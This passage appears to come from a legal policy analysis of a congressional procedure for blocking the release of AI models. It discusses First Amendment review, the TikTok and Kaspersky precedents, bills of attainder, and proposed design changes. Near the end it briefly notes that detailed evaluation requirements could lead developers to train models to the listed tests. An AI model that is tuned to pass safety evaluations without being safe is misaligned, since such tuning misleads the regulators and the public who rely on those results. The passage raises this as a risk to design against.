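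How closely a court examined the resolution would depend on whether it saw the law as aimed at content. If it did, the law would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Otherwise the law would only have to be substantially related to an important one, which is much easier to show. Mark and Scher think courts could treat safety tests either way, since most of them examine the text a model writes. They find some support in a 2010 ruling that shows a future danger can justify a restriction. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve disputes peacefully, without requiring proof of a planned attack. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a risk of biological weapons more readily than a risk that people will lose control of AI.

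The TikTok case is the closest test of a law that names one company. In 2024 Congress required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and used a test that is easier for the government to pass, because Congress's concern about China collecting Americans' data was unrelated to what people said on the app. The Court accepted singling out TikTok because of its size and foreign control, but stressed that a law against another company would need its own analysis.

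An American developer is not under foreign control, so Congress would need a different reason for singling it out. A large, measured increase in its model's hacking ability might be enough. A resolution like the June order against Fable 5 would be hard to defend in court if the developer could show that weaker models on the market did the same things, because the court would ask why Congress had blocked only one of them.

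The second objection comes from the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. A law can name a company without breaking the ban. Courts ask whether the burden resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves another purpose, and whether Congress meant to punish. In 2018 a federal appeals court used this test to uphold a law that barred government agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company. The law protected federal networks, and Kaspersky remained free to sell to everyone else. The same court rejected TikTok's attainder claim in December 2024, and the Supreme Court did not take up that question.

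A resolution against a model would burden its developer more than the Kaspersky law did, because it would close the whole market to the model. It would be legally safer if it let the developer fix the problem and apply again, just as the TikTok law gave the app's owner a way out by allowing a sale. In court, a record of members debating test results would help the government, while speeches about teaching a company a lesson would help the developer.

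Mark and Scher advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and from when. If the statute says a developer has no right to release a model until the window closes, a resolution passed before then takes away no right the developer already had. A law withdrawing a model after release would be easier to challenge.

### Changes to the design

Four changes would deal with some of these weaknesses.

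| Change | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Committee leaders can extend the window to 60 days | Time for a proper evaluation, two floor votes and an override | Longer delays, more overlapping windows and a constitutional problem |
| Clearances expire after a year | A second review, with evidence from real use | More notices, uncertainty for customers and no effect on open weights |
| Emergency waivers cover only hosted models for selected defenders | The executive can't rush out a release that nobody can recall | Some people with a genuine need have to wait |
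| The clock starts only when the notice includes the required evidence | Congress doesn't lose days waiting for documents | Disputes over what is complete, and a greater risk of leaks |

An extension would help most by giving Congress more time. In a 60-day window, a resolution could reach the president as late as day 48 or 49 and still become law without a signature. But if committees had extended every window in the fall of 2026, all eight models would have been under review at once from November 18 to December 6. A committee's request for an extension may also be unconstitutional under *Chadha*, because it would make a developer wait another month without Congress passing a law. Khawam raises a similar doubt about giving committee holds legal force. Congress could avoid the constitutional problem by writing the longer period into the statute for particular cases, such as open weights or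 notices that arrive just before a recess.

An expiring clearance would give Congress another vote on a model. That vote would be no easier to win, but it would be better informed, because after a year of use Congress would know whether criminals had misused the model and whether its safeguards had worked. Many models would be obsolete by then, so the rule would matter mainly for those that businesses had come to depend on, which are also the most disruptive to withdraw.

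Waivers need tighter limits here than in the arms sales law, where secretaries of state have used them on at least nine dates since 2019. But leaving them out, as the AI OVERWATCH Act does for chips, would go too far. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in hospital software, the government could have good reason to let hospitals use a new model that day. A waiver limited to named defenders and hosted access would cover that case, and the developer could end access if the model caused trouble. Open weights should get no waiver, because a mistaken release could never be reversed.

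Requiring evidence would improve the quality of a decision the most, but someone has to judge whether a notice is complete. The secretary has an interest in finding it complete. GAO would be more independent, but it works for Congress, and the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress can't give executive powers to GAO's head. As a workable compromise, the secretary could certify the notice, GAO could report publicly within five days on anything missing, and a court could settle serious disputes. Detailed requirements could also encourage developers to train models for the listed tests, so the classified part of the evidence should change from one model to the next.
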